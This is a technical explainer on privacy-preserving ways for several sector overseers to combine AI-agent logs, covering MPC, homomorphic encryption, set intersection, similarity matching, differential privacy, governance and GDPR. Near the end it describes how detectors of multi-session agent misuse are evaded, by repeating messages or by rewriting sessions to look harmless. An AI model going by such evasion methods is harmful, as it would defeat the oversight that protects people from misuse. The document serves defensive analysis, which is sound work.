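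Running a trained neural network takes much less computation than training one. Suppose the servers have already joined the six logs and described each agent by 100 numbers, such as its payments or the hours in which it was active. A neural network with layers of 64, 32 and one unit needs about 8,500 multiplications for each agent. About 470,000 of the million agents appear in at least one log. At CryptDough's speed on a local network, the servers could score all 470,000 in less than half a minute.

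### What is still too slow

Some queries still take a lot of computation, even with sorting. Investigators of money laundering may want to find payments that go in a circle, from one account through two others and back to the first. Such a query joins the payment records to themselves in a loop, which requires ORQ to compare every pair of rows. The published version of ORQ also can't search for a word or phrase inside a longer text, so it can make little use of a log's free-text fields. The data owners have to agree on each query before the servers run it.

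Running a large language model over all the logs is much further from practical. The largest model Faisal and colleagues timed is VGG16, an image classifier from 2014. Three servers on a local network used it to classify 192 pictures in 51 seconds. VGG16 needs about 15 billion multiplications per picture, so the servers did nearly 60 billion a second. That is far more than the 168 million a second measured for separate multiplications, because the servers can add up many products before exchanging a message.

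A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 7 billion multiplications to process one token (a word or part of a word). At VGG16's rate, this takes about 0.12 seconds. If each of the six logs has ten entries for each of its 100,000 agents, and each entry has 50 tokens, one day's logs contain 300 million tokens. One set of servers would need more than a year to process them, so keeping up would take over 400 sets. This estimate is optimistic, because a language model also performs many other operations, some of which are slow in MPC.

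Each overseer could instead run a language model on its own log, without MPC, to assign each entry a short code for its apparent purpose, such as "prepares to make many phone calls". The servers could then sort and count the codes as quickly as any other column. However, each model would process only one log, so it would have to classify a server rental without the records of the phone numbers and accounts that followed.

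## Homomorphic encryption and matching by similarity

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets someone without the key compute on encrypted data, and the result stays encrypted. One overseer can send another an encrypted question and get back an encrypted answer, with no other messages. The computers do much more arithmetic than in MPC but spend hardly any time waiting for one another.

### Hiding a bit in a noisy equation

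Most current schemes hide a message in a linear equation with a small error. Köstler and Guimarães (2026), in *TUTTI*, give the equation as

*b* + *as* = *m* + *e* (modulo *q*)

where *s* is the secret key, *m* is the message and *e* is a small random error called noise. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). Without the noise, anyone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could solve for *s* with ordinary algebra. With it, nobody knows a feasible way to find *s* when *s* consists of thousands of numbers.

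In a toy version, the key *s* is the single number 123, *q* is 1,001 and *m* is one bit. The noise *e* is always even, so *m* + *e* is odd when *m* is 1 and even when it is 0. To encrypt a 1 with *a* = 456 and *e* = 6, the sender sets *b* to 976, because 976 + 456 × 123 = 57,064, which leaves 7 modulo 1,001, the value of *m* + *e*. The key holder repeats this calculation, gets 7 and reads 1 because 7 is odd. Another encryption of 1, with *e* = 4, is the pair (*a*, *b*) = (310, 914), which gives 5.

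Someone without the key can add the two ciphertexts part by part. The result is (766, 889). From this, the key holder gets 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Because 12 is even, the bit is 0, which is the XOR of 1 and 1.

Multiplication uses the expansion

(*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*s*)(*b*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*s*) = *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + (*a*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub>)*s* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*s*².

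Someone without the key can compute the three coefficients, here 173, 626 and 219. The key holder then computes 173 + 626 × 123 + 219 × 123², which leaves 35, or 7 × 5. Since 35 is odd, the bit is 1, the AND of 1 and 1. With XOR and AND, HE can compute any function, as MPC can. The product has three parts, but the key holder can publish a helper key that lets others turn it back into a pair.

Noise grows faster under multiplication than under addition, because the noise terms are multiplied together. If someone multiplied two results of 35, the key holder would get 1,225, which leaves 224 after subtracting the modulus of 1,001. Since 224 is even, the decrypted bit would be 0 when the right answer is 1. Real schemes leave more room for noise by using a modulus more than a hundred digits long. Many also divide the ciphertext and the modulus by the same factor after each multiplication, which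 shrinks the noise but uses up one "level" of the modulus.

When the levels run out, the server must refresh the ciphertext, which is called bootstrapping. Craig Gentry showed how to do this in 2009. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key, and the server runs the decryption formula on that encrypted key. The result is a new encryption of the same message, and its noise comes only from this computation.

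The reduction modulo *q* is the difficult part because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Conventional methods approximate it with a long polynomial. Köstler and Guimarães instead turn each number into an angle, with *q* as a full turn, so multiples of *q* leave the angle unchanged. Adding angles is the same as multiplying points on a circle, so the decryption becomes a product of many factors that a server can compute in parallel.

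### Integers, approximate numbers and bits

| Schemes | One ciphertext holds | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| BFV, BGV | Thousands of exact integers | Matching identifiers, counting |
| CKKS | Thousands of approximate numbers | Similarity scores, neural networks |
| TFHE, FHEW | One bit or small integer | Decisions about a few values |

Matching identifiers requires exact integers, because a slightly wrong identifier belongs to a different agent. CKKS treats encryption noise as a rounding error, which does no harm if a similarity score comes out as 0.9301 instead of 0.93. TFHE refreshes a ciphertext quickly and can apply a small lookup table to the encrypted value at the same time.

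These differences are shrinking. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe et al., 2026) uses CKKS to apply lookup tables to thousands of small integers at once. On the same consumer graphics card, TFHE took 2.2 milliseconds to refresh one bit and CKKS took 5.2 milliseconds to refresh 16,384. Overseers with whole logs to process would therefore have little use for TFHE.

### Run times and hardware

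Bootstrapping usually takes longer than any other operation, so its speed is a good measure of the field's progress. The first three times in the table below come from Köstler and Guimarães, and the rest from Agulló-Domingo and colleagues.

| Hardware | What it refreshes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One processor core | 32,768 numbers, conventional CKKS | About 9 seconds |
| 32 processor cores | 32,768 numbers, conventional CKKS | 1.09 seconds |
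| 192 processor threads | 4,096 numbers, TUTTI | 46 to 83 milliseconds |
| Consumer graphics card | One bit, TFHE | 2.2 milliseconds |
| Consumer graphics card | 16,384 bits, CKKS | 5.2 milliseconds |
| Workstation graphics card | 16,384 numbers, CKKS | 4.8 milliseconds |
| Simulated special-purpose chip | A full CKKS ciphertext | 0.9 milliseconds |

The 4.8-millisecond result is accurate only to about one part in 170 and leaves room for one more multiplication. Cerium, a system built for higher precision, takes 14.5 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics card, is accurate to about one part in a million and has 18 levels left. One company advertises 7 milliseconds at similar precision, but Agulló-Domingo and six colleagues note that it has disclosed no details, so nobody can check the figure. Four of the seven work at Duality Technologies, which sells privacy software, though their paper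 does explain its methods. Several groups have designed chips for HE, but these exist only as simulations or prototypes.

Ciphertexts are also large. A typical one consists of two polynomials with 16,384 coefficients each. If each coefficient has 400 bits, the ciphertext is about 1.6 MB. It can hold 16,384 identifiers, which works out to about 100 bytes of ciphertext per identifier, but it is just as large if it holds only one.

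### Who holds the key

If the banking overseer has the key, it can encrypt a question and send it to the cloud overseer. The cloud overseer computes the answer from its own log, which it doesn't need to encrypt, and returns a ciphertext that only the banking overseer can read.

To combine their logs, six overseers would have to encrypt them under the same public key, and whoever held the matching secret key could decrypt everything. They can avoid this by splitting the secret key. Each overseer picks its own random piece, and the full secret key is the sum of the pieces, but nobody ever computes that sum. They can still create a joint public key, because each can publish its own noisy contribution and anyone can add these up.

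Decryption then needs every overseer's piece of the key. Suppose two overseers hold 50 and 73, which add up to 123, the key from the example. To decrypt (456, 976), the first computes 456 × 50, which leaves 778, and the second computes 456 × 73, which leaves 255. The sum 976 + 778 + 255 leaves 7, as before. But anyone who saw 778 could work out that the first piece was 50, so each overseer adds its own even noise before publishing its result. If they publish 780 and 259, the total leaves 13, which is still odd.

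In this arrangement, any overseer can block a result by refusing to decrypt it, and a single broken server has the same effect. The overseers could use Shamir's secret sharing so that any four of the six can decrypt, but then four colluding overseers could also read all the logs. Before contributing, each overseer should check that it is decrypting the agreed result and not somebody's log, which it can do by repeating the calculation on the same ciphertexts.

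Query A would be quick under a joint key if all agents came from one numbered register. Each overseer would encrypt a list of a million 0s and 1s showing which agents were in its log. Adding the six lists would give an encrypted count for each agent, and a lookup table would turn counts of three or more into 1 and lower counts into 0. On a consumer graphics card, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues applied a table of this size to 32,768 values in 16.6 milliseconds, so a million would take about half a second. They used an ordinary key, and a joint key would probably be slower because it produces more noise.

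The overseers also have to decide who may read a result. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that protects the data AI agents pass to each other. By default, only people who may see all the inputs may read a result. *AgentCrypt* gives the example of a manager who may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She could ask for her own salary if Charlie earns over $100,000 and Bob's otherwise, and the answer would tell her whether Charlie earns more than that. The default rule prevents this because the result depends on Charlie's salary. The rule would be too strict for the six overseers, because if none may read another's log, none could read any cross-sector result. They would need *AgentCrypt*'s exception, which lets someone approve a particular function in advance and decide who may see its output.

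### Looking up a watchlist

*Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) describes an agency that wants to know which banks serve the people on its watchlist, without showing the banks the list or seeing their other customers. Similarly, the banking overseer might have a watchlist of 50 agents and want to know which of them appear among the 100,000 in the cloud log.

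Homomorphic encryption can test for a match by subtracting and multiplying. Suppose the cloud log contains the identifiers 3, 8 and 11, and the banking overseer sends an encrypted *y*. The cloud overseer computes (*y* − 3)(*y* − 8)(*y* − 11) and multiplies the result by a secret random number. If *y* is 8, the answer is 0. If *y* is 7, the product is 16, but the random number hides this value, so the banking overseer learns only that there was no match.

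A single product with 100,000 factors would need 17 levels, so the overseers first sort the identifiers into bins:

1. Both use the same hash function to assign each identifier to one of 16,384 bins. The cloud overseer fills every bin up to 32 entries with dummies.
2. The banking overseer puts each identifier from its watchlist into the slot for its bin, fills the other slots with different dummies, and sends all 16,384 slots in one ciphertext.
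3. The cloud overseer computes the product for every slot at once. With 32 factors, this takes five levels and no bootstrapping.
4. It multiplies each slot by a random number, adds noise to hide how it got the result, and returns the ciphertext.
5. The banking overseer decrypts it and looks for zeros.

If two watchlist identifiers fall into the same bin, which happens about 7% of the time, the banking overseer needs a second ciphertext. The 31 multiplications should take a second or two on one processor core. The cloud overseer doesn't learn which identifiers are on the watchlist or how many there are.

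Private set intersection can also be built from homomorphic encryption. For logs of 100,000 entries, this has little advantage over faster protocols based on an oblivious pseudorandom function. But those protocols send a value for every entry in the log, which would be around 10 GB for a billion entries. With homomorphic encryption, communication grows much more slowly than the log, so it suits matching a short watchlist against a very long log.

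HE can also retrieve a particular row from a numbered table. The banking overseer encrypts a list with a 1 at the row it wants and 0s elsewhere, and the cloud overseer multiplies each row by the matching encrypted digit and adds up the results. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) replaces this long list with a short encrypted index, from which the server computes a series of powers. This reduces communication but requires more computation on the server.

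### Comparing entries by meaning

A watchlist finds only agents that somebody already suspects, and it needs a shared identifier. Query C looks for entries that serve a similar purpose but share no identifier. The usual tool for this is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

If embeddings had only two numbers per text, a server rental for call software might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), a purchase of phone numbers (0.6, 0.8) and a hospital booking (−0.6, 0.8). The inner product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. For the first two texts it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and for the first and third it is 0. When all the embeddings have geometric length 1, as these do, the inner product runs from −1 to 1 and measures similarity directly. Real embeddings contain many more numbers.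 The model in *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) produces 768 per text, which takes about 3 GB for a million texts.

CKKS is well suited to this calculation. The cloud overseer encrypts its embedding, and the banking overseer multiplies it by its own unencrypted embeddings. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) uses this design for searching documents, because multiplying a ciphertext by an ordinary number takes little computation and adds little noise. The products are in different slots, so the banking overseer sums them by repeatedly rotating a copy of the ciphertext and adding it back. Summing four products takes two rotations, first by two places and then by one, and summing 768 takes ten.

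However, the banking overseer must not return the scores themselves. Each score gives a linear equation in the 768 numbers that make up one entry's embedding. After 768 different questions, the cloud overseer could solve for those numbers exactly, and an embedding reveals a good deal about its text. The banking overseer therefore has to compare each score with the cut-off while the score is still encrypted, and this comparison takes up most of the running time.

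If two logs have 100,000 entries each, comparing every entry in one with every entry in the other produces 10 billion scores. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues applied a smooth step function to 32,768 numbers in 7 milliseconds on their workstation card. At that rate, comparing all the scores with the cut-off would take about 36 minutes, plus the time to compute the inner products. Their precision of about one part in 170 would also make it hard to distinguish a score of 0.90 from one of 0.91.

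MPC seems to be faster here. At the rates that Faisal and colleagues measured for CryptDough on a local network, the multiplications for one pair of logs would take about two minutes and the comparisons five and a half. All 15 pairs would take about two hours. If each log had a million entries, the same job would take eight days. Even if only one in a million pairs of unrelated entries passed the cut-off, the six smaller logs would produce about 150,000 false matches.

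Searching for one entry takes far less computation. Isozaki (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched 1.39 billion embeddings with an encrypted query in about six seconds. The right answer was among the top ten results 90% of the time. The system is fast because it shortens the embeddings and scores only a small set of promising candidates. The usual way to find candidates, according to *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (2026), is to divide the embeddings into clusters and search only the few closest to the query. A server that can see which clusters are searched learns roughly what the query is about. Running Isozaki's search once for each of 100,000 entries would take about a week.

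### Fuzzy private set intersection

Fuzzy PSI finds pairs of entries that lie within a chosen distance *δ* of each other, and most protocols use a grid to avoid comparing every pair. Suppose each entry has two coordinates, *δ* is 1 and the grid cells are 2 wide. One overseer has an entry at (3.5, 2.2). An entry within 1 of it in each coordinate could lie in any of four cells, so the overseer lists all four. The other overseer lists only the cells that contain its own entries. If it has an entry at (4.1, 1.9), that entry's cell is one of the four, so the two entries become a candidate pair, and a second private step checks the distance between them.

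An entry with *d* coordinates can have 2<sup>*d*</sup> neighbouring cells, which is 256 for eight coordinates and a 232-digit number for 768. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for entries with more coordinates, in which the work required grows only in proportion to *d*, and tests it with 16 to 64 coordinates. The protocol assumes that, within each party's set, the ranges of ±*δ* around the entries do not overlap in any coordinate. If a party held 100,000 embeddings with coordinates between −1 and 1, *δ* could be at most 0.00001, so only practically identical texts would match.

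*Efficient Fuzzy PSI under One-Sided Assumptions* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) requires only one party's entries to be spread out, with no two in the same cell, but the number of cells again grows as 2<sup>*d*</sup>. Agent logs would probably break even this assumption, because many entries would be nearly alike. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public register of agents and found 49,187 whose descriptions followed a single template. Fuzzy PSI is better suited to matching locations or fingerprints than to matching log entries by meaning.

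### Locality-sensitive hashing

Unlike ordinary hashing, locality-sensitive hashing gives similar inputs the same output more often than dissimilar ones. For embeddings, the overseers can agree on a random direction and give each entry a 1 if its embedding has a positive inner product with that direction, and a 0 otherwise. Two entries whose embeddings are at an angle *θ* get the same bit with probability 1 − *θ*/180°.

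One bit carries little information, so the overseers combine 16 bits into a string and compute 20 such strings for each entry. Two entries become a candidate pair if at least one string matches.

| Similarity of two entries | One string matches | At least one of 20 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.4% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 0 | 0.0015% | 0.03% |

The method would miss 17% of the pairs with a similarity of 0.9. Doubling the number of strings would reduce this to 3% but roughly double the number of unrelated candidates. If unrelated entries typically had a similarity of 0, 3 million of the 10 billion pairs would remain as candidates. But log entries share much of their vocabulary, so 0.5 may be more realistic, which would leave 300 million.

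The overseers could compare the strings with ordinary PSI, since two strings either match exactly or not at all, but this would reveal a lot about both logs without narrowing the search. At a typical similarity of 0.5, each entry would share a string with about 3,000 entries in the other log, so PSI would return nearly every string as a match. The overseers could instead keep the candidates hidden in MPC, but this is a join with duplicates on both sides, so the servers would have to either learn the number of matches or compare every pair. For logs of 100,000 entries, comparing every pair from the start is probably better. Hashing becomes worthwhile for longer logs, where the overseers would have to accept some missed pairs and some leakage.

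### Matching sets of transfers between two banks

*Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies locality-sensitive hashing to a real case of separately held records. A launderer may send money from one account through many intermediaries to a single destination. If the source and destination are at different institutions, each institution sees only half of the pattern, but both record the transfers between them. The set of transfers leading away from the source should therefore be nearly the same as the set leading to the destination.

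The algorithm looks for such pairs of sets:

1. For each account, an institution follows the money through its own records and lists the crossing transfers it reaches.
2. It applies 100 hash functions to each set and keeps the smallest value from each. Two sets have the same smallest value with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity, the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together.
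3. It groups these values into bands and stores each band in a Bloom filter, a row of bits in which every stored item sets a few positions to 1. A lookup never misses a stored item, but in these tests it wrongly reported one that wasn't there about 1% of the time.
4. It sends the filters to the other institution, which looks up the bands of its own sets. If enough of them match, the other institution flags the account and sends back the matching values, so that the first can find the other end.

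With *K* bands of *r* values each, two sets with similarity *s* share at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − *s<sup>r</sup>*)<sup>*K*</sup>. In one version, which uses 20 bands of five values, this probability is almost 100% for a similarity of 0.8, 80% for 0.6 and 19% for 0.4. A launderer could therefore avoid detection by mixing in enough unrelated transfers. A second version estimates the similarity from the share of bands that match, which reduces false matches.

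Tian and colleagues tested the second version on one day of transactions from Alipay, a Chinese payment service, and E-Commerce Bank. Filtering reduced the data from more than 200 million accounts and 300 million transactions to about 49 million accounts and 34 million transactions. In a random sample of 100 groups that the algorithm had flagged, 59 had more than half of their accounts reported as illegal, another 39 had at least one such account, and two had none. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds real laundering, but its recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many groups it missed.

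Artificial data allow a comparison with pooled records. The table shows the results for 100,000 accounts divided equally between two institutions.

| Method | Records | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues' second version | Separate | 98% | 92% |
| Tracing money from account to account | Pooled | 86% | 90% |
| MultiGIN, a neural network | Pooled | 99% | 91% |

Keeping the records separate didn't itself improve detection. The new algorithm ignores very small sets of transfers, which simple tracing tends to flag. About 10% of the accounts in this test were illicit, an unrealistically high share. In another artificial dataset, only 0.014% were illicit, and the precision of simple tracing fell to 3%. The corresponding share in our six-overseer example is even lower, at 0.001%.

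Each institution sent about 13 MiB for the small datasets and 75 MiB for the larger ones, which had up to 7 million transactions. The slowest run took about three and a half minutes on one machine.

The privacy guarantee is much weaker than for PSI, because Tian and colleagues don't prove that the filters hide the sets. Both institutions know the hash functions and all the crossing transfers. In the second version, each band has two values, each from a single transfer. An institution could therefore take any two transfers and check whether the other's filters link them to the same account, with occasional false matches. Replacing the filters with PSI would stop an institution from testing most such guesses afterwards, though it could still enter invented sets.

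The algorithm could work for agents wherever two sectors record the same event. If 20 agents rent servers with 20 cards, the payments appear in both the cloud and banking logs. The bank might trace the cards to one account, and the cloud overseer might see that all the servers are used for one customer. Nobody has tested this on agent logs. The algorithm also requires exact identifiers for the shared payments, so it wouldn't answer Query C.

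### Similar purpose as a sign of a shared plan

No published study appears to have tested whether similar entries in separately held agent logs reveal a shared plan. Several studies have used embeddings on agent records for other purposes, such as *TraceDance* (2026), which grouped 20,000 agent sessions by type of task to build benchmarks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes about 6,200 records of agents at work, but it tests whether a monitor can find the harm within a single record.

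The closest test is *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), which looked for harmful projects that a user had divided among many sessions. It compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The first judged each session separately. The second used embeddings to pick out the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks and gave these to a language model. The paper's own detector, also called Magnet, kept a list of the harmful capabilities each user had obtained so far.

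| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96% | 45% |
| Most suspicious messages, by similarity | 94.5% | 72% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75% |

Similarity clearly helped, but the detector compared messages with known attacks rather than with one another. All the sessions were also in one place, under one user ID, and covered only two kinds of harm. The detector was also easy to disrupt. When Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one session 25 times, its recall fell from 59% to 43% on the attacks in this test.

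Even full access to the records may not be enough to detect a plan. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, gave a language model every message from all the sessions in order. Its recall fell by about half on attacks rewritten to make each session look harmless. Recall fell less for a detector that kept only the 50 most relevant fragments. The test had 54 scenarios in each set and used models from one company, so the exact figures could easily change.

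A more basic reason to doubt Query C is that the steps of a cross-sector plan complement each other but needn't be similar. The log entries for renting a server and opening a payment account may have little in common, even when both serve one fraud. Meanwhile, the 49,187 agents with the same template would form about 1.2 billion similar pairs without any shared plan. Embeddings seem more likely to link agents that are all doing the same thing, such as the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

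Magnet's lists may be a better starting point for the six overseers. Each overseer could record, for every operator, which of the capabilities needed for a known type of plan the operator had obtained in its sector. Combining the lists takes one multiplication per capability per log, which both HE and MPC can do with little computation. But the overseers would again need a linking key for operators, and experts would have to describe each type of plan in advance.

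## What results reveal, who controls the queries, and false or missing entries

Private set intersection, MPC and homomorphic encryption protect everything in the logs except what can be inferred from the result, and they don't check whether the logs are accurate or complete. Six overseers could therefore run such a protocol flawlessly and still expose innocent people or miss a plan.

In the six-overseer example, even the correct answer to Query A reveals a lot. Each day, about 8,100 innocent agents in the health log also appear in at least two other logs by chance, and the health overseer would learn this about every one of them. An agent's absence from the answer can be just as informative. Suppose the transport overseer sees that an agent paid for its ticket by card and must therefore be in the banking log too. If Query A doesn't return that agent, the transport overseer knows that it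 appeared in none of the other four logs that day.

### Isolating one agent by subtraction

Releasing only a count looks safer than releasing identifiers. But suppose the health overseer runs a private count with the cloud overseer twice, and leaves one agent out the second time. If the count drops from 10,012 to 10,011, that agent is in the cloud log. For a health list *H*, a cloud list *C* and an agent *a* in *H*,

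|*H* ∩ *C*| − |(*H* without *a*) ∩ *C*| = 1 if *a* is in *C*, and 0 if it is not.

Refusing to release small counts doesn't prevent this, because both counts are large. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of the EU's data protection authorities, give the example of a company that publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form a team that earns €480,000, so the sixth must earn €70,000.

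Overlapping time windows create the same problem. If the two-hour batch from 10:00 to 12:00 returns an agent and the batch from 9:00 to 11:00 doesn't, at least one log recorded the agent between 11:00 and 12:00. Running Query A on the same logs with thresholds of three and four would also show which agents appear in exactly three of them.

An overseer can also test many agents without a separate count for each. If it knows that exactly one of 1,024 agents is in the other log, it can find that agent with ten counts by halving the list each time. The variant of PSI that adds up attached numbers can be faster still. An overseer that chooses the numbers and learns the total could attach 1, 2, 4 and 8 to four agents. A total of 5 would mean that the first and third are in the other log, since no other combination adds up to 5. With 64-bit totals, one run would test 64 agents.

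In 2025, Falzon and Tang developed an attack of this kind on Private Join and Compute, a published protocol that adds up numbers attached to items both sides hold. A participant that followed every step but chose its inputs strategically could break the privacy of the other side's inputs. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to protocols that reveal the union of two sets or only the union's size, and to a Meta protocol that matches records by several identifiers.

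Other attacks need only the number of matching items. Guo, Han and colleagues present two that infer whether a particular item is in the other party's set. The second relies on items with certain features being more likely to appear in real sets. For example, an attacker who wanted to find patients' agents in a health log could start with agents that had recently searched for clinics. Jiang, Du and Yan, of TikTok, also use repeated runs to infer one person's membership from counts alone, and argue that earlier methods measured this kind of leakage poorly.

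None of these attacks breaks the encryption. They mostly need repeated runs, and overseers who run a query every day would provide them. Nobody appears to have tried the attacks on agent logs, but identifiers and counts work the same way in those logs. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper.

Subtraction works best when the other log stays the same between runs. The overseers could therefore answer each query only once for each day's logs. The rule would prevent them from correcting a mistake or trying another threshold, and it would give less protection to agents that behave the same way every day.

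### Differential privacy

A more general defence is to add random noise to the result, so that one agent's record hardly affects it. A method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e<sup>ε</sup>* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives stronger protection. When *ε* is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of the record as with the other.

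For a count that one record can change by at most 1, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at 0. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 1.4 when *ε* is 1. This is negligible for a count of 10,012. But the difference between two such counts has noise with a standard deviation of 2, so the health overseer could no longer tell whether leaving out one agent had lowered the count by 1.

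The health overseer could still repeat the count 100 times and average the results, which would reduce the standard deviation to 0.14. The overseers therefore have to set a limit, called the privacy budget, on the total *ε* of all the answers they release. If they released one count a day for a year with a total *ε* of 1, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 516. This is only 5% of the 10,000 or so innocent agents that any two logs share, so the counts would still show whether agents were combining two sectors more often than a few months earlier.

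Differential privacy is much less suitable for finding individual agents. Suppose the overseers count the logs that contain each agent, add noise with an *ε* of 1 to each count, and flag every agent whose noisy count is at least 2.5.

| Logs that contain the agent | Innocent agents | Chance of a flag | Innocent agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 531,441 | 4% | 21,800 |
| 1 | 354,294 | 11% | 39,500 |
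| 2 | 98,415 | 30% | 29,800 |
| 3 | 14,580 | 70% | 10,200 |
| 4 or more | 1,270 | 89% | 1,100 |

With this noise added, Query A would return about 102,000 innocent agents instead of 15,850, and it would miss 30% of the plans that touch exactly three sectors. Even then, the noise would hide only whether an agent appeared in any one log. Hiding everything an agent did that day would require noise six times as large, because the agent could be in all six logs.

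The problem follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a cleverer way of adding noise wouldn't solve it. Suppose a method protects an agent's whole record with an *ε* of 1 and flags 90% of the agents that have a plan, missing 10%. If such an agent's record were empty, the probability of no flag could be at most 2.7 times as high, or 27%. The method would have to flag at least 73% of the agents that had done nothing in any of the six sectors. A much larger *ε* would allow far fewer false flags, but with an *ε* of 10, one agent's record could make a result 22,000 times as likely, which is hardly any protection.

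*Differentially Private Two-Party Set Operations* describes protocols that return either a differentially private count or a differentially private version of the matching set. The protocols use homomorphic encryption, and their communication grows only with the size of the smaller list. They would suit overseers that wanted to publish statistics about agents, but not an overseer looking for one hidden plan, because differential privacy is meant to conceal whether any single entry is present.

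### Who decides what to ask

If noise can't protect individuals from a search meant to find them, much depends on who controls the searches. Lowering the threshold in Query A from three to two would raise the number of innocent agents in the answer from about 15,850 to about 114,000, and the aggregator would need less time. Someone has to decide whether to allow such a change.

The cryptography can give each overseer a veto. In over-threshold PSI, the threshold determines the shape of the curve on which the shares lie, so an aggregator can't lower it unless the participants prepare new shares. In MPC, every server runs its own copy of the program, and with some protocols a single server can stop a changed query by refusing to run it. With a jointly held key for homomorphic encryption, any overseer can refuse to help decrypt the result. These vetoes only work if people check what they approve.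 An administrator who routinely approves software updates could easily miss a new threshold in one of them.

Watchlists are harder to control because the protocol hides them. When the banking overseer looks up 50 agents in the cloud log, the cloud overseer can't see whether they belong to suspected fraudsters or to journalists. An outside approver, such as a judge, could check the reason for each entry and sign the entries that are justified, and the protocol could reject unsigned ones. The list would stay hidden from the cloud overseer but not from the approver, who would need good security, enough time to review requests, and the independence to refuse them.

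To judge whether a lookup was justified, an auditor also has to see, besides the list of queries, the function, the threshold or watchlist, the approvals, the number of matches and what the overseer did with them. It should be able to open some of the inputs too, since the record "50 identifiers checked, two found" would look the same for a legitimate search and an abusive one. The auditor should not belong to any of the six overseers, and none of them should be able to dismiss it.

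### Searching for people with the same tools

A serious objection is that none of this is specific to AI agents. Query A returns identifiers that appear on several lists, and those could be phone numbers instead of agent identifiers. A government could replace the six logs with lists of a bookshop's customers, phones near a protest and donors to an opposition party, and the same protocol would return the people on all three. The overseers might not need new data, since agent logs already reveal a lot about people.

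Privacy protection could even make such a system easier to introduce. A parliament that would reject a central database might accept a network in which nobody sees the raw records. Its members would be correctly informed about the protocol but would still know little about what the government could learn from the answers to queries.

One reply is to allow only fixed, public queries. Each server could hold a short list of approved programs and run no others. Outsiders could then see that the system searches for a server rental followed by a phone number and a payment account, and not for visits to particular clinics. But people planning a fraud could also read the queries, then stay below the threshold or change the order of the steps. A public query can still be harmful, and it can contain a private watchlist.

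Requiring several approvals makes it harder for one official to misuse the system. For example, four of the six overseers might have to agree to each new query. This provides little protection if all six answer to the same minister. Approvers from a court, a parliament and a civil society group would be more independent, but they would be slower and would depend on the overseers for most of their information about a case.

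Query logs discourage misuse if someone reads them. Each new entry can include a hash of the one before, so that anyone with an earlier copy would notice if an overseer deleted or rewrote an entry. However, the log records only what happens inside the system. If two MPC server operators privately combined their shares, they could run any search without leaving an entry.

Legal limits can restrict how an answer is used after it is revealed, which the cryptography does not do. A law could allow overseers to use a match only to investigate a named type of crime, require them to delete it after 30 days, and bar its use in immigration or tax cases. Exceptions tend to matter most, because a law that lets police request any record held elsewhere could also let them request the matches.

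These safeguards work better against an official who breaks the rules than against a government that changes them. Software is easy to change, but a common identifier in every sector's log would be hard to remove once thousands of firms relied on it. Giving agents a different pseudonym in each sector, and deleting the links between them after a few weeks, would limit what a later government could search, but it would also limit searches for plans that take months.

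### When protected data are still personal data

The legal position depends first on whether shares and ciphertexts count as personal data, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected from shareholders and creditors after Banco Popular failed. The board passed some of the comments to the audit firm Deloitte under pseudonyms. The court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone, and may be anonymous for a recipient that can't identify the people behind them.

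But the court also held that the board should have told people about the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether that organisation can identify the person. For the overseers, this suggests that encryption wouldn't remove the duty to tell people where their data might go.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, if data are personal for the organisation that decides why and how to process them, a company that processes them on its behalf must also treat them as personal. An MPC server that works on the overseers' instructions would therefore probably have to comply with the GDPR, even though it sees only random-looking numbers. The draft also distinguishes encryption from anonymisation, because encryption is meant to be reversible.

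An independent server operator's shares, by contrast, would count as personal data if the operator was reasonably likely to get the missing pieces from someone else. The draft assumes that a legal ban on getting them normally makes this unlikely, unless there is evidence that people ignore the ban. It does not treat a contract as equivalent to a legal ban, so a law against combining shares would do more than a promise between operators to keep the shares from counting as personal data.

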